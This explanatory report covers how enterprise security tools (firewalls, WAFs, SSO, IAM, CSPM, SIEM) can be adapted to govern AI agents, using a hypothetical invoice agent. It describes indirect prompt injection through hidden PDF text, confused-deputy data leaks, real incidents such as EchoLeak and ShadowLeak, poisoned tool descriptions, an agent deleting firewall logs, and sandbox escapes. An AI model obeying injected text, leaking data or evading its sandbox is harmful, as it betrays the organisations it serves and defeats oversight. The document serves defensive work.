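# Adapting firewalls, single sign-on, access management and other enterprise security tools to govern AI agents

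## The six security tools and what AI agents change

Companies control who and what can use their computer systems with standard security tools, nearly all of which are older than the language models now used on those systems. Six of these tools are widespread. Network firewalls restrict which machines can exchange traffic, and web application firewalls (WAFs) inspect the requests that reach a website. Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person log in once and then use many applications. Identity and access management (IAM) sets what each person or program may do. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks the settings of rented infrastructure, and security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs and searches them for signs of attack.

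An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Agents log in, open connections, send requests and leave records, as other software does, so all six security tools already apply to them to some extent. It is harder to say how well they apply, because designers built each tool for a particular kind of user or program, and agents don't closely resemble any of these.

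### Where the tools came from

Network firewalls appeared as organisations began to connect their networks. In *Network Firewalls*, Ingham and Forrest date the first ones to about 1987 and trace them to routers that kept a fault on one network from spreading to its neighbours. The early Internet served a small community that valued openness. That changed after a run of break-ins and the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and organisations set up checkpoints between their own machines and everyone else's. A basic firewall reads the header of each packet of data (source and destination address, protocol, port, direction of travel) and passes or drops the packet according to a list of rules. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends blocking all inbound and outbound traffic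 that the rules do not expressly permit. The rules on which outside destinations a system may connect to are called egress control.

This arrangement bases trust on location. *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who called firewalls "barriers between 'us' and 'them' for arbitrary values of 'them.'" A basic packet filter also cannot identify the user behind the traffic, because an address belongs to a machine.

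Once companies had moved business onto websites, their firewalls had to let web traffic in, and attackers hid their attacks inside it. Web application firewalls (WAFs) were built to stop these attacks. The Web Application Security Consortium's *Web Application Firewall Evaluation Criteria* (2006) introduced them as a new breed of product, and Scarfone and Hoffman still described them as relatively new three years later. A WAF stands in front of a web server and reads the content of each request, decrypting it where necessary. With a negative security model, the WAF admits every request that doesn't match a known attack, so it only works against attacks that have a recognisable form. With a positive model, someone describes what valid requests look like, for instance a username field of limited length, and the WAF rejects everything else. The consortium thought the positive model could be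 more secure, but only for a team that understands the application very well, and it warned of the upkeep when the application changes often.

Company staff were accumulating passwords. Each business application had developed as a separate security domain with its own username and administrator's screen, as The Open Group's *X/Open Single Sign-on Service (XSSO)* (1997) describes. With single sign-on (SSO), the user proves their identity once, to a primary domain, which then confirms it to the other systems. Those systems rely on the primary domain to identify the user correctly and protect the login data. OASIS (2002), a standards consortium, later approved SAML 1.0, a format for passing such confirmations between the sites of different companies. SSO identifies who logged in and assumes that the same person is doing the work. The 1997 specification did not cover letting a user sign on with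 only a subset of their permitted attributes, which is roughly what someone would want when handing a limited task to somebody else.

Identifying a user doesn't determine what that user may do, and a large organisation can't decide this separately for every file. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that industry and civilian government were wrong to rely on discretionary access control, in which users can pass on access to the things they control. They described an alternative, role-based access control. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) explained that administrators attach permissions to roles and then assign users to those roles. IAM systems grew around this idea and its successors. They check an identity, a requested operation and a resource, then allow or deny the request. NIST's *Identity & Access Management* describes the field's aim as giving the right "people and things" the right access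 at the right time, so software accounts have long had a place in it. The ideal is least privilege, which means that a principal (any person, agent or service that can hold an identity and permissions) gets only the permissions its task needs. To apply this, an administrator must be able to list those permissions in advance.

Cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools read the configuration of a cloud environment, compare it with a list of good practices and known risks, and report the differences. The research firm Gartner coined the term, according to TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)*, and Rapid7 (2019) gives an earlier name, cloud infrastructure security posture assessment. The tools arose with the rented cloud, where one wrong setting can open a private database to the whole Internet. Guidance from the US National Security Agency, dated 22 January 2020, ranked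 misconfiguration as the most prevalent cloud vulnerability (Virtualization Review, 2020). On the same day, Microsoft disclosed that a misconfigured database had exposed 250 million technical support accounts. Gartner (2026) still attributes most cloud incidents to users' errors in configuration and identity. The method relies on dangers being visible in the settings, and so treats a correctly configured system as more or less safe.

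SIEM came last in the chain because it depends on data from the other tools. Firewalls, servers and login systems all write logs, and by the early 2000s large organisations had far more of them than anyone could read. Two Gartner analysts, Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams, named the category in 2005. A SIEM system collects events from many sources, converts them to a common format and applies rules across them. Fifty failed logins followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar country would raise an alert, though each event alone might mean nothing. An analyst then decides what to do. The approach depends on attacks leaving records that differ from those of ordinary work, and on an analyst reaching the alert before the damage is done.

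Two terms from firewall management help to sort these tools. Ingham and Forrest describe a protocol in which a central server, the policy decision point, holds the rules and supplies them to the firewalls, which act as policy enforcement points. More generally, a decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and an enforcement point blocks it or lets it through. A simple firewall does both jobs itself. An IAM system may decide in one place and leave a dozen applications to enforce the decision, while SSO supplies the identity on which the decision depends. CSPM and SIEM, in their original form, inspect settings and records from outside the request path, and somebody acts on the findings afterwards.

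### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid systems that combine AI models with conventional software. A language model only produces output, mostly text. A conventional program gathers the model's input, reads its output and arranges for any tool calls in that output to run. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email or querying a database.

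Consider an invoice agent in the accounts department of a manufacturing company. A payments clerk has instructed it to process whatever arrives in the shared mailbox to which suppliers send their invoices. It has four tools:

- one reads the mailbox;
- one searches the store of supplier contracts;
- one schedules payments in the finance system;
- one sends email to suppliers.

The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server and calls a model hosted by an outside provider. The agent uses its own account to read the mailbox and the contracts and to send email. When it schedules a payment, it acts for the clerk, who has delegated part of their authority to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls such a delegation a grant, meaning authority for a task under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.

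The data differ in how trustworthy and how sensitive they are. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send text to it. The contract store holds confidential prices for every supplier, including suppliers that compete with one another. The finance system holds the suppliers' bank details.

The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and using external tools and data. A server for each tool publishes a list of functions, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The agent's program shows this list to the model, passes the model's tool calls to the right server and brings back the results. MCP has no identity system of its own. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) points out that it relies on existing standards, chiefly OAuth. OAuth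 uses tokens, which are digital credentials that a service checks before it allows a request. Each token has a scope, which defines what the holder may do.

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a bill for €4,800. The program combines the clerk's instruction, the tool descriptions and the new message into one text. The model reads this text and returns a tool call to search the contracts for the supplier's name. The program runs the search, which finds an agreed price of €4,800 and payment within thirty days, and adds this result to the text. The model reads the longer text and returns a call to schedule a €4,800 payment for the end of the month. After the finance system confirms, the model returns a call to email the supplier about when to expect the money. The program sends the email, and the loop ends because the model's next output contains no tool call.

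If the contract had said €4,300, the next call would probably have been an email asking about the difference. No programmer wrote that branch; the model produced each step from the text that had built up so far. Booth and colleagues treat this repeated exchange between model and program as characteristic of agents. In every round, an enforcement point can intervene after the model proposes an action and before it is carried out.

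### Assumptions that agents put in doubt

Zhou and Zhang observe that in a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which. A reviewer can therefore read a payroll program and list every database it will access. An agent chooses its sequence of calls as it runs, and two routes to the same goal may need different permissions, so permitting the task does not settle which routes are permitted. If the invoice agent cannot read a scanned bill, it might ask the supplier for a clean copy. With a wider set of tools, it might instead upload the scan to an online conversion service, which would get the invoice paid but also disclose it to a company that nobody approved. In a NIST call for public comment, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

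Employees have always been unpredictable in this sense, and IAM copes with them, which is a reason to expect much of it to carry over to agents. But companies give people broad roles partly because people understand what a role is for and are held accountable for abusing it. They give software accounts narrow permissions because the code is known. An agent has a software account but chooses its steps at run time, so neither justification quite fits.

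How much freedom an agent has is also a design choice. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, including how trustworthy their inputs are, who defines their workflow and what kinds of action they can take. They find that more flexible agents can generally be attacked in more ways. The invoice agent is near the flexible end on all three of those dimensions, though its set of tools is fixed. The company could instead hard-code the order of steps and use the model only to extract the amount from each document. This would reduce much of the trouble described here, but it would also make the agent less useful for unusual invoices.

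The next difficulty, prompt injection, has no close precedent in dealing with employees. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives all its input as one body of text, in which the clerk's instruction and a stranger's email differ only in wording and position. A model may learn to give one more weight than the other, but the format doesn't guarantee that it will. Injection is direct when the attacker can write into the user's input, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads. The indirect kind matters most for the invoice agent. A supplier's PDF could include a line in white type on a white background, invisible to the clerk, saying that the system must email the current contracts of all other packaging suppliers to a given address before approving the invoice. The attacker needs only the address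 of a mailbox that accepts documents from outsiders, not a password or access to the company's network.

Attacks of this kind have happened outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues cite a case of attackers using prompt injection to access private repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their review of the literature up to October 2025 covers 51 attack methods and 60 defences.

They also distinguish prompt injection from the supply of false data. An invoice that gives the wrong bank account but contains no instructions can still misdirect a payment if the agent copies the number into its tool call. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and an injection filter (a classifier or rule set that tries to detect prompt injection in text) won't catch it because the document contains no injection. Zhou and Zhang point out that a document may supply facts that bear on a decision without having any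 authority to approve one. An invoice can show how much the supplier is asking for, but it cannot authorise a change of bank account, let alone the release of somebody else's contract.

This raises the question of whose authority an agent is using. A trusted program can be tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it, a problem Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

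The invoice agent could easily become one, because it can open the contract store and the packaging supplier cannot. If the white text works, the agent reads the contracts of the supplier's rivals and emails them out. It passes the checks at each step because its account is genuine, its role includes reading contracts, and its job includes emailing suppliers. The logs show a search and a message much like the others that day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies in four other countries, describes a similar hypothetical. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate.

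Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but either can occur alone. Injected text that only makes an agent write a misleading summary does not exploit anyone's permissions. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider openly asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the logs and deletes them, although the insider belongs to no group with that right. Checking the insider's own permissions would have prevented this, but even a perfect injection filter would not have, because there was no hidden text to detect.

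The last issue is speed. Booth and colleagues expect the scale and range of automated actions to grow, potentially exponentially, as agents spread. Their paper is meant to prompt discussion and has no measurements to support this forecast, but simple arithmetic shows the problem. If the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day with six tool calls each, a reviewer who spends one minute on every call needs forty hours to check one day's work. Software has worked faster than people for decades, and organizations usually managed this by reviewing the code once, before it ran, and then letting it repeat the approved steps. That review covers much less when the steps are not in the code, and checking each step as it happens takes more staff than the agent saves.

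These difficulties affect each of the six tools at a different point. The table lists each tool's original job, the function that appears to carry over to agents, and the assumption that agents put in doubt.

| Tool | Original job | Function that appears to carry over | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | Pass or block traffic between networks | Limiting the destinations an agent can connect to | Trust follows location, and an approved connection serves an approved purpose |
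| Web application firewall | Reject harmful requests to a web application | Inspecting what goes into and out of an agent | Attacks have a recognisable form, or someone can describe valid input exactly |
| Single sign-on | Establish a user's identity once for many applications | Tying an agent's session to a known person or account | Whoever logged in is the one acting |
| Identity and access management | Decide which principal may do what to which resource | Giving each agent an identity and a limited set of permissions | An administrator can list a task's needs in advance, and a valid permission implies a proper request |
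| Cloud security posture management | Find risky settings in rented infrastructure | Finding agents and checking how their owners have configured them | Correct settings mean safe behaviour |
| Security information and event management | Collect logs and detect attacks across them | Recording what agents do and raising alerts | Attacks look different from normal work, and people can respond in time |

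## Network firewalls: controlling where an agent can connect

A firewall can limit an agent without any information about the agent's purpose or reasoning. It only has to sit on the route the agent's traffic takes and have a list of destinations, which makes it the easiest of the six tools to adapt to agents. Making sure all the traffic takes that route is harder, because an agent that can run programs has many ways to open a connection.

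### One connection, step by step

The most detailed public designs are for coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both combine a sandbox with a proxy. In a sandbox, the operating system limits the files and connections a program can reach. A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs.

Suppose the invoice agent has a similar sandbox and an extra tool for running commands, so that it can handle odd file formats. Faced with an unreadable scan, the model returns a command that would upload it to an online conversion service. In the design that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, the connection would go as follows:

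1. The command starts inside the sandbox, and so does any program it launches. On Linux, the sandbox has a network namespace of its own with no link to the real network, so a direct connection fails.
2. Settings inside the sandbox point the command to a proxy, which runs outside it.
3. The proxy reads the name of the requested host and compares it with lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the host is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its network address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the one where programs on a rented server can fetch credentials. Otherwise it opens the connection.
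5. If the host is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or holds it until someone decides. After a refusal, the agent receives an error that names the host.

Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. Docker's *Network policies* describes much the same arrangement for its agent sandboxes. Each sandbox has a filtering proxy and blocks lower-level connections that would bypass it.

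Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, and OpenAI says that Codex's default mode keeps the network off until the user enables it. Both tools apply default deny, the policy that Scarfone and Hoffman recommended for whole networks in 2009, to a single program. OpenAI uses a looser version for its own staff, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

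Network rules also depend on file rules. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a compromised agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access. It might, for instance, edit the settings file that lists the allowed domains.

### Address, domain or full request

A firewall rule based on address and port works for any protocol, whether or not the traffic is encrypted. But cloud services change addresses often, so a list of addresses is hard to keep accurate. One address may also serve thousands of unrelated websites, so the list tends to allow more traffic than its author intended.

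A domain rule checks the name of the host. Agent developers probably chose domain rules because people can easily review a list of names. Encryption hides nearly everything else from the proxy, which can tell that an agent contacted a code-hosting site, but not which project it opened or what it sent. The program making the connection also supplies the name, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might exploit this through domain fronting, in which a connection openly names a permitted host but reaches a different one.

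The proxy has to decrypt a request to check all of it. The sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate so that the proxy can read each message, encrypt it again and send it on. Decryption lets the proxy distinguish a search from an upload, but it also exposes every password and contract in the traffic to the proxy, and somebody has to write rules for each service. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic advises companies that need stronger guarantees to supply a proxy that does.

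Some products partly control what an agent can do over a connection, as well as where it can connect. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits Codex's cloud version to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the request types that normally only read. This prevents ordinary uploads, though a GET request can still carry data in its web address. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code goes further for code repositories. It sends all repository traffic through a proxy, which checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch chosen for the task. The proxy then attaches the real credential, which never enters the sandbox.

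### Rules for the invoice agent

Without the command tool, the invoice agent needs only a handful of destinations. A reasonable rule set might look like this:

| Traffic from | May reach | What the rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The model provider's service | Domain |
| Agent's program | The four tool servers | Address and port |
| Mailbox tool | Company mail server, to read the invoice mailbox | Full request |
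| Contract tool | Contract store, to search it | Full request |
| Payment tool | Finance system, to schedule payments | Full request |
| Email tool | Company mail server, to send messages | Address and port |
| Any of these | Nothing else | Block and log |

Giving each tool its own row is a form of network segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and controlling the traffic between them. The contract tool has no route to the Internet, so an attacker who took it over could not use it to send the price lists out directly.

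The same method separates agents from one another. If the company also runs an agent that answers customers' questions, that agent should have its own server and its own list, which should leave out the finance system. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. Segmentation is less effective when two agents share a permitted service. If both can write to and read from the same mailbox, text planted in one agent can reach the other without either agent making a forbidden connection.

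### How firmly a block holds

Under these rules, the proxy blocks the upload to the conversion service, whether the model chose it through poor judgement or because of instructions hidden in white text in a PDF.

Restrictions on the agent's own tools are weaker than network rules. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a browser agent from navigating directly to a particular website, but the agent reached it by searching for the site and clicking on the result. Both routes end in a request to the same host, so a network rule would have blocked either one.

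The guarantee disappears if the agent can get around the proxy, and commercial products leave several openings for convenience. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if it cannot start, commands run without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside. Usually a person or a second model must approve this, but if the user has already set a rule allowing that command, the rule also approves the retry. In one mode, the model lists the extra hosts a command needs and a classifier reviews the list. The destination rule then depends on the judgement of two models, which a firewall was meant to avoid. Administrators can close these openings by fixing the list of allowed hosts, forbidding retries outside the sandbox and making the program exit if the sandbox is unavailable.

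The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, its web-fetching tool and any local tool servers run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the entire program in a container or virtual machine so that one boundary covers them all.

Sandboxing takes some trouble to set up, but it gives companies a practical benefit by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic found that it cut these prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. People who approve prompts all day tend to stop reading them, so fewer prompts may improve security as well as speed. Anthropic did not report how often tasks failed because the sandbox blocked something they needed.

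### Traffic the company firewall cannot sort

An agent that runs on an employee's laptop without a sandbox has the employee's network access. If the employee can use a file-sharing site, the agent can too. The office firewall can't block the site for the agent alone, because the agent's traffic and the employee's come from the same machine. The company has to run the agent in a separate environment before the firewall can apply separate rules to it.

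Hosted agents create the opposite problem, because their traffic may never pass through the company's network. In June 2025, researchers reported an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can connect to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request sending the data came from the service's own servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. Only the operator of the hosted agent could have restricted where those requests went. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

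### When data leaves through a permitted domain

The rule set above would not stop an agent from following hidden text in an invoice and emailing out other suppliers' contracts, because the contract store and the company mail server are both on the list of allowed destinations. Stopping the email would require a rule about recipients or the data being sent, and IAM controls permissions inside a service.

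Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and company files, had a flaw of this general kind. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. An email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the case from public records and found that both an injection filter and a filter on links in Copilot's answers had failed.

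The last control to fail was a form of egress control, a content security policy that listed the domains from which the user's screen could load material while displaying an answer. The policy blocked unlisted domains, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service, and with it everything that service would do for a caller. The service would fetch outside addresses for anyone, so data could leave through Microsoft's own domain. It was in effect a confused deputy, a program whose legitimate access an outsider can use.

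Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published in June, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's outside communications in some contexts and began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. In July, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, which does not cover methods that are still undiscovered.

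The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another flaw, discovered by the security company Varonis, that attackers could have used to obtain emails and authentication codes. This time the trusted service was Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The Next Web noted that a content security policy that trusts Bing would let the outgoing request through. Microsoft fixed this flaw too, before any known exploitation.

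Reddy and Gujral recommend short lists of allowed domains, without wildcards, and an internal proxy for any outside material that an answer needs. They ran no experiments, so their ranking of defences is theoretical, but the advice follows from the two cases. A reviewer who adds a domain to a list should check what the services there will send onward, and to whom. Anthropic similarly warns about allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's, because data could leave through a service that many programmers need every day.

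### Confining tool servers

The rules so far depend on the company knowing what its tools do, but many MCP servers come from outside developers and run as ordinary local programs, with all the access of the user who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in its own container, which starts with no privileges. A file supplied with the server lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves specific directories and hosts. The container looks up the addresses of the approved hosts, sets firewall rules that allow connections to them, and blocks all other traffic.

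The firewall filters by IP address rather than by the domains the user approves, so an unrelated website at the same address as an approved one would also become reachable. The container installs the server's software before the network rules take effect, so the list of approved domains doesn't restrict code that runs during installation.

The researchers collected 296 popular servers and used language models to write the declarations. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, so turning the network off would break most of them. The team then sent 96 declarations to the servers' developers. Most never replied, but 17 of the 21 who gave a verdict accepted the declaration as it stood. The researchers' reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on those 21 verdicts.

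To test enforcement, they first wrote a server designed to steal a private login key. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and when file access was restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their count, the container blocked nine attacks, including one in which a maps server secretly switched to the attacker's address. It missed the other five because they stayed within the approved limits or never touched files or the network. In one of these, the description of a harmless-looking clock tool contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. Every connection went to an approved destination. The invoice agent has the same weakness, since a poisoned tool description could change the account number in a payment call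 while the traffic to the finance system looked the same as usual to the firewall.

The container added up to about 0.4 seconds to server startup, and then an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac. That is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete under these limits, which would matter more to a company deciding whether to use them.

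### Checking a browser's requests

Some agents work through a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Rules about clicks make little sense for these agents, because clicking the same spot on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the clicks produce. It is a Chrome extension, so it can examine requests before the browser encrypts them.

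It relies on a new kind of file, the agent sitemap, in which a website's developers list the important requests and what each one does. On the code-hosting platform GitLab, for example, one request adds a login key to the user's account. Developers or administrators then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. A shop could permit purchases below $50 and also count them, so that an agent can't get around the limit with two purchases of $49. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the narrowest suitable policies based only on the user's request, not on web content that might contain an injection, and the user confirms the choice.

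On 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, each of the three models tested chose the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. They did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a maximum price. They got both the policies and the values right on 81% to 97% of shopping tasks, depending on the model.

The team wanted a harder security test than the existing benchmark, whose attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against any model they tried. They wrote 12 scripts that acted directly on GitLab, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent, and tried to do things such as delete projects and steal access tokens. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

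This is good evidence that the enforcement works even when the model has failed entirely. But it can't show what share of real attacks the system would stop, because all 12 attacks needed an action that the policy forbade. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with permission to comment could still put a secret in a comment.

Loading a series of GitLab pages took between 7.25% and 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap. As with AgentBound, nobody measured completed tasks from start to finish, but some failures are predictable. The system refuses a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because it names no website, and the agent will get stuck halfway if the model picks too few policies. Website owners also have to write sitemaps and keep them up to date. The researchers wrote theirs by hand for 51 GitLab functions. If a site's sitemap is missing or wrong, the user again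 depends on the model's own resistance to attack.

### Agents that need the open web

A short list suits the invoice agent because its destinations are known in advance. A research agent, however, needs to reach sites that nobody has listed, and Kim and colleagues consider web agents particularly exposed to injection and data theft because they visit such sites.

One option is Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's setting for ChatGPT users who face serious threats. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Instructions hidden in a stored page can still reach the model and distort its answer, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, but an attacker has fewer ways to receive data.

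Lockdown Mode greatly reduces what ChatGPT can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users lose agent mode and deep research, and OpenAI says some risk remains through connected apps. An accounts department could accept these drawbacks for an agent that only processes invoices. If it later asked the agent to compare current prices on suppliers' websites, stored copies might be out of date, and loading each live page would send a request to a server that somebody else controls.

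## Web application firewalls: filtering what an agent reads and sends

Network rules let the invoice agent receive and send email regardless of what the messages contain. A security tool has to examine the content to block hidden instructions in incoming email or a competitor's prices in outgoing email. Web application firewalls (WAFs) do this for websites, and companies now put similar filters around agents.

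### How a WAF scores a request

Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules from the software security non-profit OWASP. Commercial firewalls from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare use it, according to *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023). The Core Rule Set's detection rules are regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters.

Suppose a website has a search box, and an attacker types in a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, in the hope that the database will run it. This attack is SQL injection. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains how the rule set deals with it:

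1. The WAF runs its rules on the request's headers and then on its body. A match adds points to the request's score, from two for a minor oddity to five for a critical one, but doesn't block anything yet.
2. The WAF compares the total with a threshold, normally five, and rejects the request if it reaches that number. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack can easily score 15 or 20.
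3. If the request passes, the application handles it and produces a response.
4. The WAF scores the response separately and withholds it if the score is too high. By then the application has already carried out the request.

Most of these rules look for known-bad input (the negative model), but a few accept only known-good input (the positive model). One of the latter checks that a request's Content-Length header contains only digits, and adds five points if it contains anything else. MDN's *Input validation* describes known-good checks as more reliable because they reject any input their author didn't anticipate.

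Known-bad rules also force a choice between missed attacks and false alarms. The Core Rule Set has four "paranoia levels". The first almost never flags a legitimate request, while the fourth catches nearly every attack but can take weeks to adjust to an application's normal traffic. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* warns that administrators who skip this work may end up disabling the rules altogether. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested the first level, which is the default, by using a scanning tool to send 901 SQL injection inputs to a test application behind ModSecurity, a widely used WAF. ModSecurity missed 109 of them, or 12%.

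### One invoice through a gateway

A gateway is a proxy that carries all of an agent's model or tool traffic so that the company can check and log it. A model gateway sits between the agent's program and the model provider, and an MCP gateway sits between the program and its tool servers. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends security controls wherever information enters or leaves an agent. When the packaging supplier's €4,800 invoice arrives, information enters or leaves the agent at five places.

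The clerk's instruction comes first. The gateway can confirm that it came from the clerk's session and scan it for suspicious text, since people paste in material from elsewhere.

Next, the mailbox tool returns the supplier's email with its PDF. Before the model receives them, the gateway can reject unexpected file types, discard text that a person couldn't see on the page, and run an injection filter on the rest. Kim and colleagues distinguish checks on content from checks on the source. A source check could hold back invoices from unknown senders, but it would accept one from an attacker who had taken over a supplier's email account.

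The model then returns a tool call, such as a contract search. The gateway receives the function's name and arguments before the function runs, so it can block the call.

The contract store returns a tool result, which the model also reads. Suppliers' lawyers wrote parts of these contracts, so the text isn't entirely trustworthy even though it comes from the company's own system. The gateway can filter the text the same way it filters the invoice, or pass only the price and payment terms to the model.

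Finally, the agent produces a summary for the clerk. The gateway can search this output for other suppliers' names and remove links or images that would load from outside. But the payment is already in the finance system by then, just as a web application has already acted when a WAF checks its response. Kim and colleagues point out that output checks can catch an attack whose text looked harmless on the way in. These checks also add delay because they must wait for the model to finish.

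An MCP gateway can also control which tool descriptions reach the model. A description can contain an injection, as one did in the AgentBound tests. The Directorate recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language, since agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The gateway can compare each description with the reviewed copy and hide any tool whose description has changed. Kim and colleagues describe one such proxy, MCP Context Protector, which requires manual review of descriptions and also checks the tools' responses. These checks don't cover a tool server that the agent's program starts on its own machine and contacts directly.

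### Checking the arguments of a tool call

Known-good checks suit tool calls well because a tool call has a fixed structure. Each MCP server publishes the arguments it expects, so the gateway starts with a partial description of valid input. A WAF administrator often has to work this out for hundreds of pages on a changing website, whereas the invoice agent has only four tools. Rules for its payment tool might look like this:

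| Argument | Format | Comparison with company records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | Six digits | Belongs to an active supplier |
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters and digits | Nobody has paid it already |
| Amount | Positive, two decimal places | No higher than the contract price |
| Bank account | Valid account number | Matches the account on file |
| Payment date | Valid date | Falls within the agreed terms |

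Programmers call the format checks syntactic validation and the comparisons semantic validation. The comparisons provide most of the protection here, because a thief's account number would pass the format checks too.

These rules stop a payment to the wrong account whether the number came from hidden text, an ordinary forged invoice or a copying error by the model, so they don't have to establish whether the invoice contained an injection. A better design would remove the bank account from the tool call and have the finance system look it up by supplier number. Changing an account would then require a separate procedure that the agent can't start.

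A call can pass every check and still be wrong. The model may pay for goods that never arrived, or hidden text may cause it to pay a disputed invoice whose amount matches the contract. Validation limits which values an attacker can get the model to submit, but the model still chooses among the valid ones.

The email tool is harder to constrain because the body of a message is free text. The gateway can require the recipient to be the supplier's registered address, so hidden text can't make the agent send contracts to a stranger. This doesn't help if the packaging supplier wrote the hidden text itself to get its rivals' prices sent to that address. The company could replace free text with a template that has slots for the invoice number, amount and date, which a contract wouldn't fit into. But the agent could then no longer write to ask why a bill for €4,800 doesn't match a contract price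 of €4,300, unless somebody had prepared a template for that too.

### Filtering natural language

Invoices and emails have no fixed structure to check, so gateways use injection filters on them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues against equating these filters with a WAF's rules against SQL injection, because a database treats commands differently from data. Programmers can therefore prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the data as a command.

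There is no such guarantee with a language model, because it receives instructions and outside text as a single input. Developers can put tags around the outside text and train the model to ignore instructions inside the tags, but this only makes an injection less likely to work.

Filters that block known attack patterns are less suited to stopping malicious instructions to an agent than to stopping SQL attacks. SQL attacks must use SQL, so they tend to contain certain characters and keywords, but an attacker can phrase an instruction in English in endless ways. For this reason, David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

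The other problem is that ordinary business documents are full of instructions. An invoice includes an instruction to pay a certain amount by a certain date. A request to use a new bank account may be fraudulent, or the supplier may have changed banks. The wording can be identical, and a filter can't determine from the text alone who wrote it or whether they had the authority to ask. Kim and colleagues attribute false alarms partly to inaccurate detection, but more to this unclear boundary between safe and unsafe instructions.

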